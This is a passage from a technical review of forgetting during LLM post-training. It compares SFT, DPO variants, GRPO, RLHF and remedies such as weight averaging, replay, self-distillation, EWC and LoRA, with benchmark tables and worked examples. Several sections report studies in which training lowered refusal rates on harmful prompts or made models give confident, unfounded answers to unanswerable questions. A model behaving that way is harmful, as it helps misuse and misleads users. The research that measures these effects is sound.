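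A similar calculation can show the loss over two real updates for some of the released models. Qwen2.5 7B answered about 60% of the questions correctly before more pretraining on mathematics and 50% afterwards. Its developers then used GRPO to turn the resulting model into a mathematics assistant, and accuracy dropped to 30%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same mathematics model on reasoning examples, accuracy rose to 57%. So the second update could add to the loss from the first or reverse most of it. The drop to 30% overstates the loss of knowledge, because the assistant often ignored the required format and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

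Losses can also build up within a single training run. Harmon and colleagues cite *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which found that models trained with either SFT or GRPO often fail problems they had solved earlier in the same run.

### Reinforcement learning on successive tasks

In earlier experiments, Lai's team found that SFT caused much larger losses than reinforcement learning over seven successive tasks, while Luo, Wang and colleagues saw sizeable losses with both. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out a task in steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in five environments: shopping online (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), making items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft),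 doing household tasks (AlfWorld) and moving around a simple grid (BabyAI).

The researchers trained a model in one environment until it stopped improving, then trained it in another. They tried all 20 ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell in 15 of them, but the average change over all 20 was a loss of only 2 points out of 100. The averages differed considerably by environment:

| First environment | Score before the second stage | Average score after it | Largest fall |
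|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | 85.9 | 1.4 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 45.2 | 3.2 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 75.0 | 9.3 |
| AlfWorld | 92.0 | 88.8 | 6.4 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 89.5 | 0.2 |

In the worst case, training on SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6. TextCraft's results are less certain than WebShop's because it had only 444 training tasks and 100 test tasks, but its score fell after training on every other environment.

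Order made a large difference for some pairs. These are the final scores in both environments:

| Pair | First-named environment trained first | Second-named environment trained first |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft / BabyAI | 74.9 / 87.6 | 86.0 / 88.6 |
| AlfWorld / BabyAI | 85.6 / 75.6 | 92.5 / 89.3 |
| TextCraft / SearchQA | 71.6 / 43.2 | 78.6 / 46.2 |

In all three pairs of environments, one training order was better for both. When the model trained on BabyAI after AlfWorld, it lost some of its AlfWorld skill and also learned BabyAI poorly, scoring 75.6 compared with 88.8 after training on BabyAI alone. A poor result after a series of updates can therefore come from failing to learn the later task as well as from forgetting the earlier one.

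Xi and colleagues suggest that a model does better in environments it has not trained on if it starts with one that gives detailed feedback, as BabyAI does, before moving to one with stricter rules and less feedback. This fits the first two pairs in the table but not the third, where the model did better after starting with SearchQA, one of the stricter environments.

The model lost skills more easily when neither stage had trained them. Before any agent training, it scored 28.6 on WebShop, and training on BabyAI alone reduced this to 10.3. BabyAI can give the agent a list of available actions, and the researchers found that the agent had come to depend on this list. Training on TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but then training on BabyAI lowered it to 23.0.

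Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments one after another. In the two sequences they present in detail, the final results were close to those from training on all five together, although forgetting was more noticeable on AlfWorld and SearchQA. They tested only a few of the 120 possible orders, and they did not test mathematics or general knowledge, where Luo, Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that repeated reinforcement learning may do more harm.

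## What happens to mathematics when the feedback includes it and when it does not

Experiments that change only the training data or only the objective can help show which one makes a model better or worse at mathematics. Most of them use either preference training on general conversation or training on mathematics alone.

### Preference training on general conversation

Many of these experiments use UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), its 63,967 prompts come from general collections such as UltraChat, ShareGPT and FLAN, and from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. None of the collections the paper names is devoted to mathematics, though some may include a little. GPT-4, not people, scored four answers to each prompt. The best answer is used as the preferred one, and a random one of the other three as the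 rejected one.

*SimPO* (2024) compared nine preference-training methods, including DPO, on these prompts. The next table gives some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in percent:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | R-DPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 18.1 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
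| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.3 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 43.9 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

Across all nine methods and four models, the GSM8K score fell in 29 of 36 cases. General knowledge hardly changed. Llama-3-Instruct trained with DPO lost 18.9 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MMLU, and it gained 7.4 on TruthfulQA, which is among UltraFeedback's sources. This fits the data view, which predicts that a model will gain on what the feedback covers and lose on what it mostly leaves out.

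But the methods in each row used the same prompts, and their results still differ by up to 37 points. Four of the nine methods (CPO, ORPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) include a separate term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability. On the two Llama models, these four changed the GSM8K score by between −4.1 and +3.7 points, while the other five lowered it by 7 to 25 points. The methods do not divide as clearly on the Mistral models. On Mistral-Base, RRHF reduced the score to 4.8%, while KTO, which lacks the term, raised it to 38.5%.

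Later experiments often found no loss at all. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), preference training on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised a model's GSM8K score from 75.8% to 79.7%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used a version of the dataset whose answers all came from models weaker than Llama 3, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on it in two ways:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
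|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 43.0 | 78.2 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 77.9 | 34.6 | 59.9 |
| DPO on the pairs | 83.9 | 43.9 | 81.1 |

SFT trained the model to copy answers worse than its own, whereas DPO taught it only which of two weak answers was better. Both runs covered the same subjects, so a lack of mathematics in the data can't explain why only SFT reduced the model's mathematical ability.

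It is unclear why the earlier study found such large losses. *SimPO* itself suggests that the cause could be the choice of data, the training settings or a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and in the tests. If the format mismatch was the cause, some of the measured loss was not a real loss of mathematical ability.

Fewer experiments fix the objective and change the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to six models with five preference datasets. The average score across all its tests rose in 27 of the 30 cases, including all six with UltraFeedback. The study also compared one of the datasets, TuluDPO, with UltraMix, a mixture created for the study. On GSM8K, Llama scored 82.5% with UltraMix and 79.5% with TuluDPO. Another model scored 82.7% with UltraMix and 76.8% with TuluDPO on GSM8K, and 49.6% and 43.1% on MATH. The choice of data therefore matters for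 mathematics, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the number of mathematical pairs.

### When the right answer becomes less likely

Adding mathematical pairs may not help if the objective handles them badly. DPO widens the margin m, which compares how much the preferred and rejected answers have changed in probability. Take a problem for which the preferred answer is a correct solution and the rejected one is a particular wrong solution:

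| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wrong solution (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The margin starts at zero and rises to

m = ln(0.20/0.30) − ln(0.02/0.20) = −0.41 + 2.30 ≈ 1.90.

With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, which is an improvement under DPO, even though the model now gives this correct solution a third less often. The loss does not depend on which other answers gain the lost probability, and those answers may be wrong.

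According to *SimPO*, Pal and colleagues (2024) were the first to observe this. They pointed out that it can hinder learning from pairs of mathematical answers, where changing one token can make a right answer wrong, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5.

A small calculation shows how the harm can arise. Up to the digit that differs, the two solutions are identical, so their probabilities cancel in the margin. At that digit, DPO favours the 4 over the 5. After it, the wording is the same again, but the model reads it in slightly different contexts. Say the next word has a probability of 0.90 after the right digit and 0.70 after the wrong one, and the contexts are so alike that training shifts the word's logit by the same amount in both. Raising the logit changes the margin at a rate of

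(1 − 0.90) − (1 − 0.70) = −0.20,

so the margin grows only if the logit falls. If it falls by 1, the two probabilities become 0.77 and 0.46. The margin has grown by 0.26, but a correct word has become less likely in the correct solution. Ten such words would cut the probability of the whole solution to about a fifth of what it was.

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

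penalty = λ × max(0, ln(old/new probability of the preferred answer)).

In the table above, the logarithm is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If λ were 5, the penalty would be about 2.03, more than the 1.90 increase in the margin, so the change would no longer reduce the loss. When the preferred answer becomes more likely, the penalty is zero and the method is the same as DPO.

*SimPO* reports that the added term preserved mathematics performance in Pal and colleagues' experiments. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) compared DPO, DPOP, DPO with an ordinary SFT term and its own method, BDPO, after training on UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. BDPO scored highest on GSM8K, so the objective still mattered when the training data required reasoning.

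In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. They found that it occurs even when small models are trained with DPO on a single prompt that calls for a one-word reply. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

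In their explanation, a token's logit is the inner product of the model's internal state and a vector stored for that token. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, the first coordinate represents negative meaning and the second emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is preferred and "Never" rejected, the direction is (−1, −1). Adding this vector to the state changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, adding it twice brings them to about 0.24, 0.0005 and 0.76. "Yes" gains probability because training moves the state away from negative meaning, and "Yes" is the least negative of the three tokens.

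For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the internal states over all the tokens of each answer. If H₊ is the sum for the preferred answer and H₋ the sum for the rejected one, their similarity score is

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred answers always lost more probability when the score was higher. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the drop, although Pal and colleagues had proposed it as a cause. This is a weak test of their point about mathematics, since few pairs of chat answers are likely to differ by a single digit.

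The most serious consequence appeared in an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each unsafe prompt, then used DPO to train it only to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Yet the training lowered refusal rates on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

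Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity prevented the loss and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did. The loss therefore came from combining an objective that depends only on the difference between answers with pairs whose answers were too alike, and more pairs of the same kind would not have prevented it. Pairs of nearly identical solutions could harm mathematics in the same way, but Razin and colleagues did not test this. They also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following.

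### Training on mathematics alone

Two teams have trained Qwen3-14B-Base on nearly the same mathematics problems with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used about 47,000 problems. For SFT, they trained on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reused this data and also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

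The table gives the scores for the Qwen model. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given answer contains made-up information. The SFT models are those trained on the teacher's long reasoning.

| Test | Huan and colleagues: before | SFT | RL | Cheng and colleagues: before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
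| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |

In both studies, training on mathematics improved performance in mathematics, but SFT damaged programming and instruction following far more than reinforcement learning did. Because both methods used the same problems, a lack of other subjects in the data can't explain the difference between them.

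Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the models. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 for a model trained by SFT on short solutions and 0.019 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. When they asked for a resignation email, the SFT model trained on long reasoning filled its reply with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit carried over from mathematics that the task didn't need.

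Some of these scores reflect the form of the answers more than ability. The same untrained model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other, so much of the first study's apparent gain of about 55 points probably came from answering in a form the scoring program could read. A score of 0.0% on HaluEval, which needs only a yes or no, is also hard to explain as lost knowledge, since guessing would do better.

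The results of Cheng and colleagues are less favourable to reinforcement learning. It lowered the Qwen model's scores on IFEval and HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues had found small gains. It lowered Qwen's scores on 6 of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma's on 10, though many of the losses were small. SFT lowered Qwen's scores on 10 of these tests and Gemma's on all 14. SFT also reduced Gemma's score on MATH500 from 80.9% to 80.3%, so training a model on a subject does not guarantee that it gets better at it.

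SFT did better than reinforcement learning on the science questions, with 56.1% compared with 47.3%. To explain such cases, Cheng and colleagues treat an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In their theory, reinforcement learning keeps every strategy that training favours and preserves the original model's proportions among them:

chance of a suitable strategy = (old probability of strategies both favoured and suitable) / (old probability of all favoured strategies).

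For example, suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a science question can be solved with B or C, the model starts with a 50% chance of choosing a strategy that works. If only A and B work on the mathematics problems, reinforcement learning drops C, and the chance on the science question falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. SFT keeps only what the teacher demonstrates, so the chance rises to 100% if the teacher always uses B and falls to zero if the teacher always uses A.

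The same demonstrations can therefore help one model and harm another. Cheng and colleagues think Qwen suffered less than Gemma because its teacher was also a Qwen model. Their proofs assume that the features of different training prompts are unrelated and that the KL penalty is vanishingly small, so the proofs explain the direction of the changes better than their size.

Cheng and colleagues also tested coverage directly, but for programming, by repeating the reinforcement learning on Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the 48,000 in mathematics. Compared with training on mathematics alone, this raised the score on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, from 23.6% to 30.2%. The score before any training was 21.0%. The mathematics score on AIME 2024 also rose, from 33.1% to 46.2%, but the IFEval score fell further, from 59.6% to 56.7%.

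The average also does not show that the model failed completely on one CodeContests problem, which requires an efficient way to add up the differences between as many as 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, the model failed all 1,024 times because every program was too slow. It had stopped using the efficient method even though the training data included programming and a program checked the answers.

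Within mathematics, the evidence of lost solutions is weaker. After training on mathematics alone, the Qwen model solved 25 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, down from 27 before training. On AIME 2025, the number rose from 23 to 25. Three of these four changes depend on one to three correct answers, so they may be due to chance.

### What training on mathematics costs elsewhere

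Some of the losses come from habits that suit mathematics but not other tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' test of tool use, a model had to request facts about axolotls from an outside program. The original Qwen model did this correctly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so the answer counted as wrong. Its score on the test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

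Other errors look more like poor judgement. In one HaluEval item, the question is which of two magazines began first, and the accompanying text shows that *Arthur's Magazine* ran from 1844 to 1846. The candidate answer is the other magazine, *First for Women*. The original model correctly rejected this answer, but the trained one accepted it.

Mathematics training can also make a model refuse less often. On WildGuardTest, which measures refusals of harmful requests, the Qwen model's score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% after reinforcement learning and to 24.5% after SFT. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found a similar change with unanswerable questions, such as a problem that leaves out a necessary number. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable mathematics questions before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards, and it became more likely to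 give a confident but unfounded answer. Refusals fell in all four models and on all three tests, one of which covered facts rather than mathematics.

The strategy theory offers a plausible reason. If every training problem has an answer, a model can earn a reward only by calculating one, never by declining. If the model initially declines an unanswerable question with probability 0.3 and otherwise calculates an answer, training favours calculation, and the chance of declining falls towards zero if the question looks enough like the training problems. Data and reward both contribute, because the training data lacks the unanswerable questions for which declining would have been rewarded.

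### Data and objective side by side

The next table arranges the evidence by training data and objective. The middle column is for experiments that train the same model in the same way and change only whether the feedback includes mathematics.

| Objective | General conversation | With and without mathematics | Mathematics or reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Mathematics fell (*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*) | Empty | Mathematics mostly rose, most other scores fell (Huan and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) |
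| DPO and its variants | Mostly fell (*SimPO*); level or higher (*ActiveUltraFeedback*; *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*) | Empty; the mixtures in *When Data is the Algorithm* differ in other ways too | GSM8K score depended on the variant (*Rethinking DPO*) |
| RLHF with a reward model | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | Not applicable, since open conversation has no answer to check | Empty; tested for programming (Cheng and colleagues) | Mathematics rose, other scores changed in both directions (Huan and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues) |

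The filled cells show that the training objective can determine whether mathematics performance drops, even when the data stay the same. They also show that feedback without dedicated mathematics doesn't always cause a loss. The RLHF row is empty because InstructGPT's developers ran no test specifically for mathematics, and the newer experiments here use DPO or checked answers instead.

An experiment to fill the middle column would need to run the comparison with both DPO and DPOP, to separate the effect of leaving out mathematics from the effect of the objective. If the right and wrong solutions in the mathematical pairs were nearly identical, plain DPO might lower the probability of both, and the result would wrongly suggest that including mathematics doesn't help.

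## What the remedies show about the cause

Until someone runs that experiment, the remedies for forgetting offer indirect evidence about its cause. Some change the data, some change the training target, and others limit how much the model changes. A remedy can work without acting on the cause, as mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's training may have done. Comparing remedies is more informative, because one may preserve an ability that another does not.

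### The cost of RLHF in a small open model

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. They chose it partly because its pretraining text is public, which they needed to test replay. They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT chatbot conversations, then trained it on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They measured performance losses relative to the fine-tuned model, before preference training, so their results, unlike InstructGPT's, concern the RLHF stage alone.

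Most of the experiments used repeated best-of-n sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. The team checked its main findings with PPO and DPO, and on models built from Mistral-7B.

As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. The prompts came from the same source throughout, as in InstructGPT's longer training run, so subjects missing from the prompts cannot alone explain that reversal.

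The result also weakens the idea that on-policy data is enough to protect a model. The model trained on its own answers, refreshed every round, and still lost earlier abilities. Similar training, regularly refreshed SFT, caused little forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but there a program checked the answers rather than a reward model ranking them.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

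The simplest remedy that Lin and colleagues tested takes place after training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one). They compared this with stopping training early, with penalties on the distance between the old and new weights, and with a distillation penalty on differences between the two models' output probabilities. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the form of the changes, and a method that averages weights during training.

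All of these remedies reduced the losses, but they also lowered the reward somewhat. The team varied the strength of each and compared how much ability the model retained at a given level of reward, and plain averaging did better than nearly all the others.

This is surprising because the three remedies are interchangeable in the two-weight model. Training on task B moved its weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). Averaging the two sets of weights with α = 0.4 gives (0.8, −0.2). Stopping training after one step gives the same point, as does a penalty of three times the squared distance from the starting weights. Each remedy only stops the model partway along the same straight line. In OpenLLaMA the remedies were not interchangeable, so averaging must have done more than keep the weights closer to where they started.

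The comparison was not quite even, though, because the team applied the penalties and LoRA while fine-tuning the starting model on a fixed set of the best answers from a finished run.

Averaging only some of the layers offered a clue to the extra benefit. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into early, middle and late parts and averaged one part at a time. Averaging the early layers raised both the reward and the scores on the older tests, so RLHF had apparently changed those layers in ways that did not help increase the reward.

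Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. When a model can use both sets, the features are less likely to all fail at once. In their simplified classifier, each model relies on n features and the two share m of them. Averaging multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by √(2n/(n + m)), which is 1.41 if they share none, 1.15 if they share half and 1 if they share all. But the gain disappears if the two tasks have nothing in common. Early layers represent words and simple patterns that most tasks need, which would explain why averaging works best there.

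The team then gave each part k of the network its own ratio:

θ_avg⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1 − αₖ)θ₀⁽ᵏ⁾ + αₖθ⁽ᵏ⁾, with the mean of the αₖ fixed at α.

The ratios are those that make the RLHF model's high-reward answers most likely. Dividing the model into three parts worked better than six or nine, probably because more ratios led to overfitting the reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, the method produced small gains without a trade-off. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%.

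By the formula, the recommended value of α = 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made, yet Lin and colleagues report no loss of alignment. They may have meant α to be the share of the old weights instead.

Averaging also has limits because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weight pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by 1.56. If the pairs are closer together, such as (1.1, 0.91) and (0.91, 1.1), the error is about 1%. Averaging is therefore safer when training has changed the weights little.

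This may be why the remedy has not worked more widely. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably reduce forgetting across post-training pipelines. Their study included much heavier training than a short RLHF run.

### Why replay lost to averaging

Lin and colleagues also mixed randomly chosen pretraining text into the RLHF training, in amounts from a quarter to four times the size of the RLHF data. Even with the most text, this replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation, although averaging uses no pretraining text.

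They attribute this to how little of the pretraining text was replayed. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens and the pretraining text to 1.2 trillion, so the largest replay sample was about 0.13% of the pretraining text. (The paper gives the coverage as 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another.) A random sample that small may contain very little of what a particular ability needs, such as French text beside its English translation.

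This is compatible with InstructGPT, where pretraining text reversed most of the losses, because replay can help a great deal and still be less effective than averaging. Ouyang and colleagues compared replay with ordinary RLHF and with a stronger KL penalty, but did not report a test of averaging. Their largest model was also nearly sixty times the size of OpenLLaMA-3B, and they used PPO on answers it generated as it trained. They gave the pretraining text extra weight in the objective, whereas Lin's team increased its influence only by adding more of it. Any of these differences could have made replay more effective for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's scores recovered more fully on SQuAD than on translation, which agrees with Lin's results.

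The two studies also agree about the KL penalty. Lin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO. Larger coefficients reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging retained much more ability at the same reward. This is probably because the penalty acts only on feedback prompts, whereas averaging pulls the weights back, which affects every prompt, including translation requests that never occurred in the feedback.

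Another of their experiments shows that old data can protect the ability it covers while leaving another largely unprotected. They used an existing method, AdaMerging, to choose a separate averaging ratio for each of the 26 layers, guided by examples of reading comprehension. The resulting model did poorly on common sense.

### Using the model as its own teacher

Newer remedies change the target of training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only a question and generates an answer. The teacher is given the same question and an expert's example answer, and training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but without a reward.

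They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, one at a time, and measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on the six benchmarks. Re-invocation is a repair after SFT in which the fine-tuned model answers general prompts and learns from the original model's probabilities.

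| New task | Before | SFT | SFT, then re-invocation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation lost at most one point on average, while SFT lost between 5 and 12. The team chose each method's settings for accuracy on the new task, so gentler settings might have reduced the loss from SFT. Re-invocation recovered between 45% and 81% of the loss and barely affected the new skill. Much of the forgetting was therefore unnecessary for learning the task.

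The distance view offers a natural explanation. On tool use, the teacher got every example right, but its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the model after SFT. However, the 0.68 was measured on the teacher, and the trained student may have ended up closer to the original model or further from it. A good teacher was also not enough by itself, since a student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than when it learned from its own answers.

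In another experiment, Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, was trained on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept the average at 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. Training on examples without reasoning can evidently teach a model to leave out some of its own, even when no human preference for brevity is involved.

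Self-distillation allows only modest changes because its target is close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to use the method to turn a model that didn't reason into one that did. Self-distillation also did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak at learning from an example in the prompt to be a useful teacher.

### When self-distillation causes forgetting

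A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), gives the teacher either feedback on the student's attempt or a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reports that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on programming. Models trained with ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers learned less and forgot more.

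That advantage disappeared in *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher had raised the score on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the series, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version that moved the teacher 5% of the way towards the student at every step fell to scores near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

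Mathematics scores fell by 22 points even though the training used no human feedback. Both methods trained on the model's own answers to the same tasks, so neither the tasks nor the use of on-policy data can explain why only one method caused such a large drop.

Wang and colleagues trace the difference to the target distribution, the one the model is trained towards. Suppose a model gives two right answers a probability of 0.2 each and wrong answers 0.6 in total. If training must make it right 80% of the time, the distribution closest to the original gives each right answer 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.2 in total. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.33. A teacher shown one particular solution might be equally accurate but give that answer 0.7 and the other right answer 0.1, which raises the divergence to 0.59. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher that favours one right answer in this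 way is always further from the original model than the closest distribution with the same accuracy.

The measurements agree with the theorem. SDPO changed the weights and the answers more than GRPO did. The weights changed most in the versions that learned from the teacher's reasoning or updated the teacher quickly, and those versions also broke down earlier or more severely over the four tasks.

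Which abilities suffered also depended on the new task. After training on a single subject, scores fell most on tests moderately similar to it, while scores on very similar and very different tests mostly improved. The score on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, fell from 62.9% to between 55.9% and 61.6%, whichever subject SDPO trained on. In the linear theory described earlier, partial overlap is also the worst case. The distance the model moved would not predict this pattern by itself, because the same movement raised some test scores and lowered others.

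### Restricting which weights change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) addresses this by protecting some weights more than others. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. In the two-weight model, task A has the input (1, 0), so only the first weight matters to it. EWC holds that weight at 1 and lets the other fall to −1, which solves both tasks.

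EWC moves the weights further than ordinary training did, yet the model forgets nothing. The two models give the same answer on B, so comparing their outputs on the new task could not distinguish them. How far the weights move can warn of forgetting, but what the model loses depends on the direction they move.

Estimating Fᵢ for a language model requires data that exercise its old abilities, and it has far more abilities than anyone can list. Lin and colleagues tested penalties that treat all weights equally, as did the simple penalty that kept Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network from learning its second task properly. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore not evidence against EWC.

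LoRA restricts the changes differently, by leaving the original weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-16 product has 32,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. This limits the form of the change but not its size, since those numbers can be large.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, LoRA reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward gained, and it generally did worse than averaging. When they applied it only to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward. When they included the attention layers, a rank of 16 was enough. Rank alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn or forget.

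More recently, Wang and colleagues tested low-rank changes by applying the restriction after training. They took the model trained on mathematics with SDPO and halved the change to its weights. In a second version, they also kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each matrix.

| Test | Original | After SDPO | Half the change | Half, 16 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 62.9 | 58.7 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
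| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 81.6 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 |

Halving the weight change recovered 84% of the loss on GPQA but only 27% on the puzzles. Keeping only 16 directions of the change recovered 69% on the puzzles, though slightly less on GPQA. The 16-direction version also kept about three quarters of the gain in competition mathematics, scoring 50.2%, but its tool use fell slightly below the original model's level on one of two tests. It is closer to the original weights than the halved version but did not do better on everything, so again it mattered which changes remained.

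### What each remedy can distinguish

The best evidence for the data view comes from remedies whose protection depends on the content of the old data. AdaMerging protected reading comprehension at the expense of common sense, and OpenAI's use of pretraining text protected abilities that a stronger penalty on feedback prompts did not. Both results show that an ability needs its own signal during an update. They do not show that feedback could provide that signal.

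Averaging, early stopping and weight penalties reduce forgetting without any old examples, which suggests that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model. But they also undo part of the reward optimisation, so their success could fit the reward view too. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is cleaner because both methods trained the model on its own answers to the same tasks. The method that moved the model further caused more forgetting, which supports the distance view for further training in general, although the comparison involved no human preferences.

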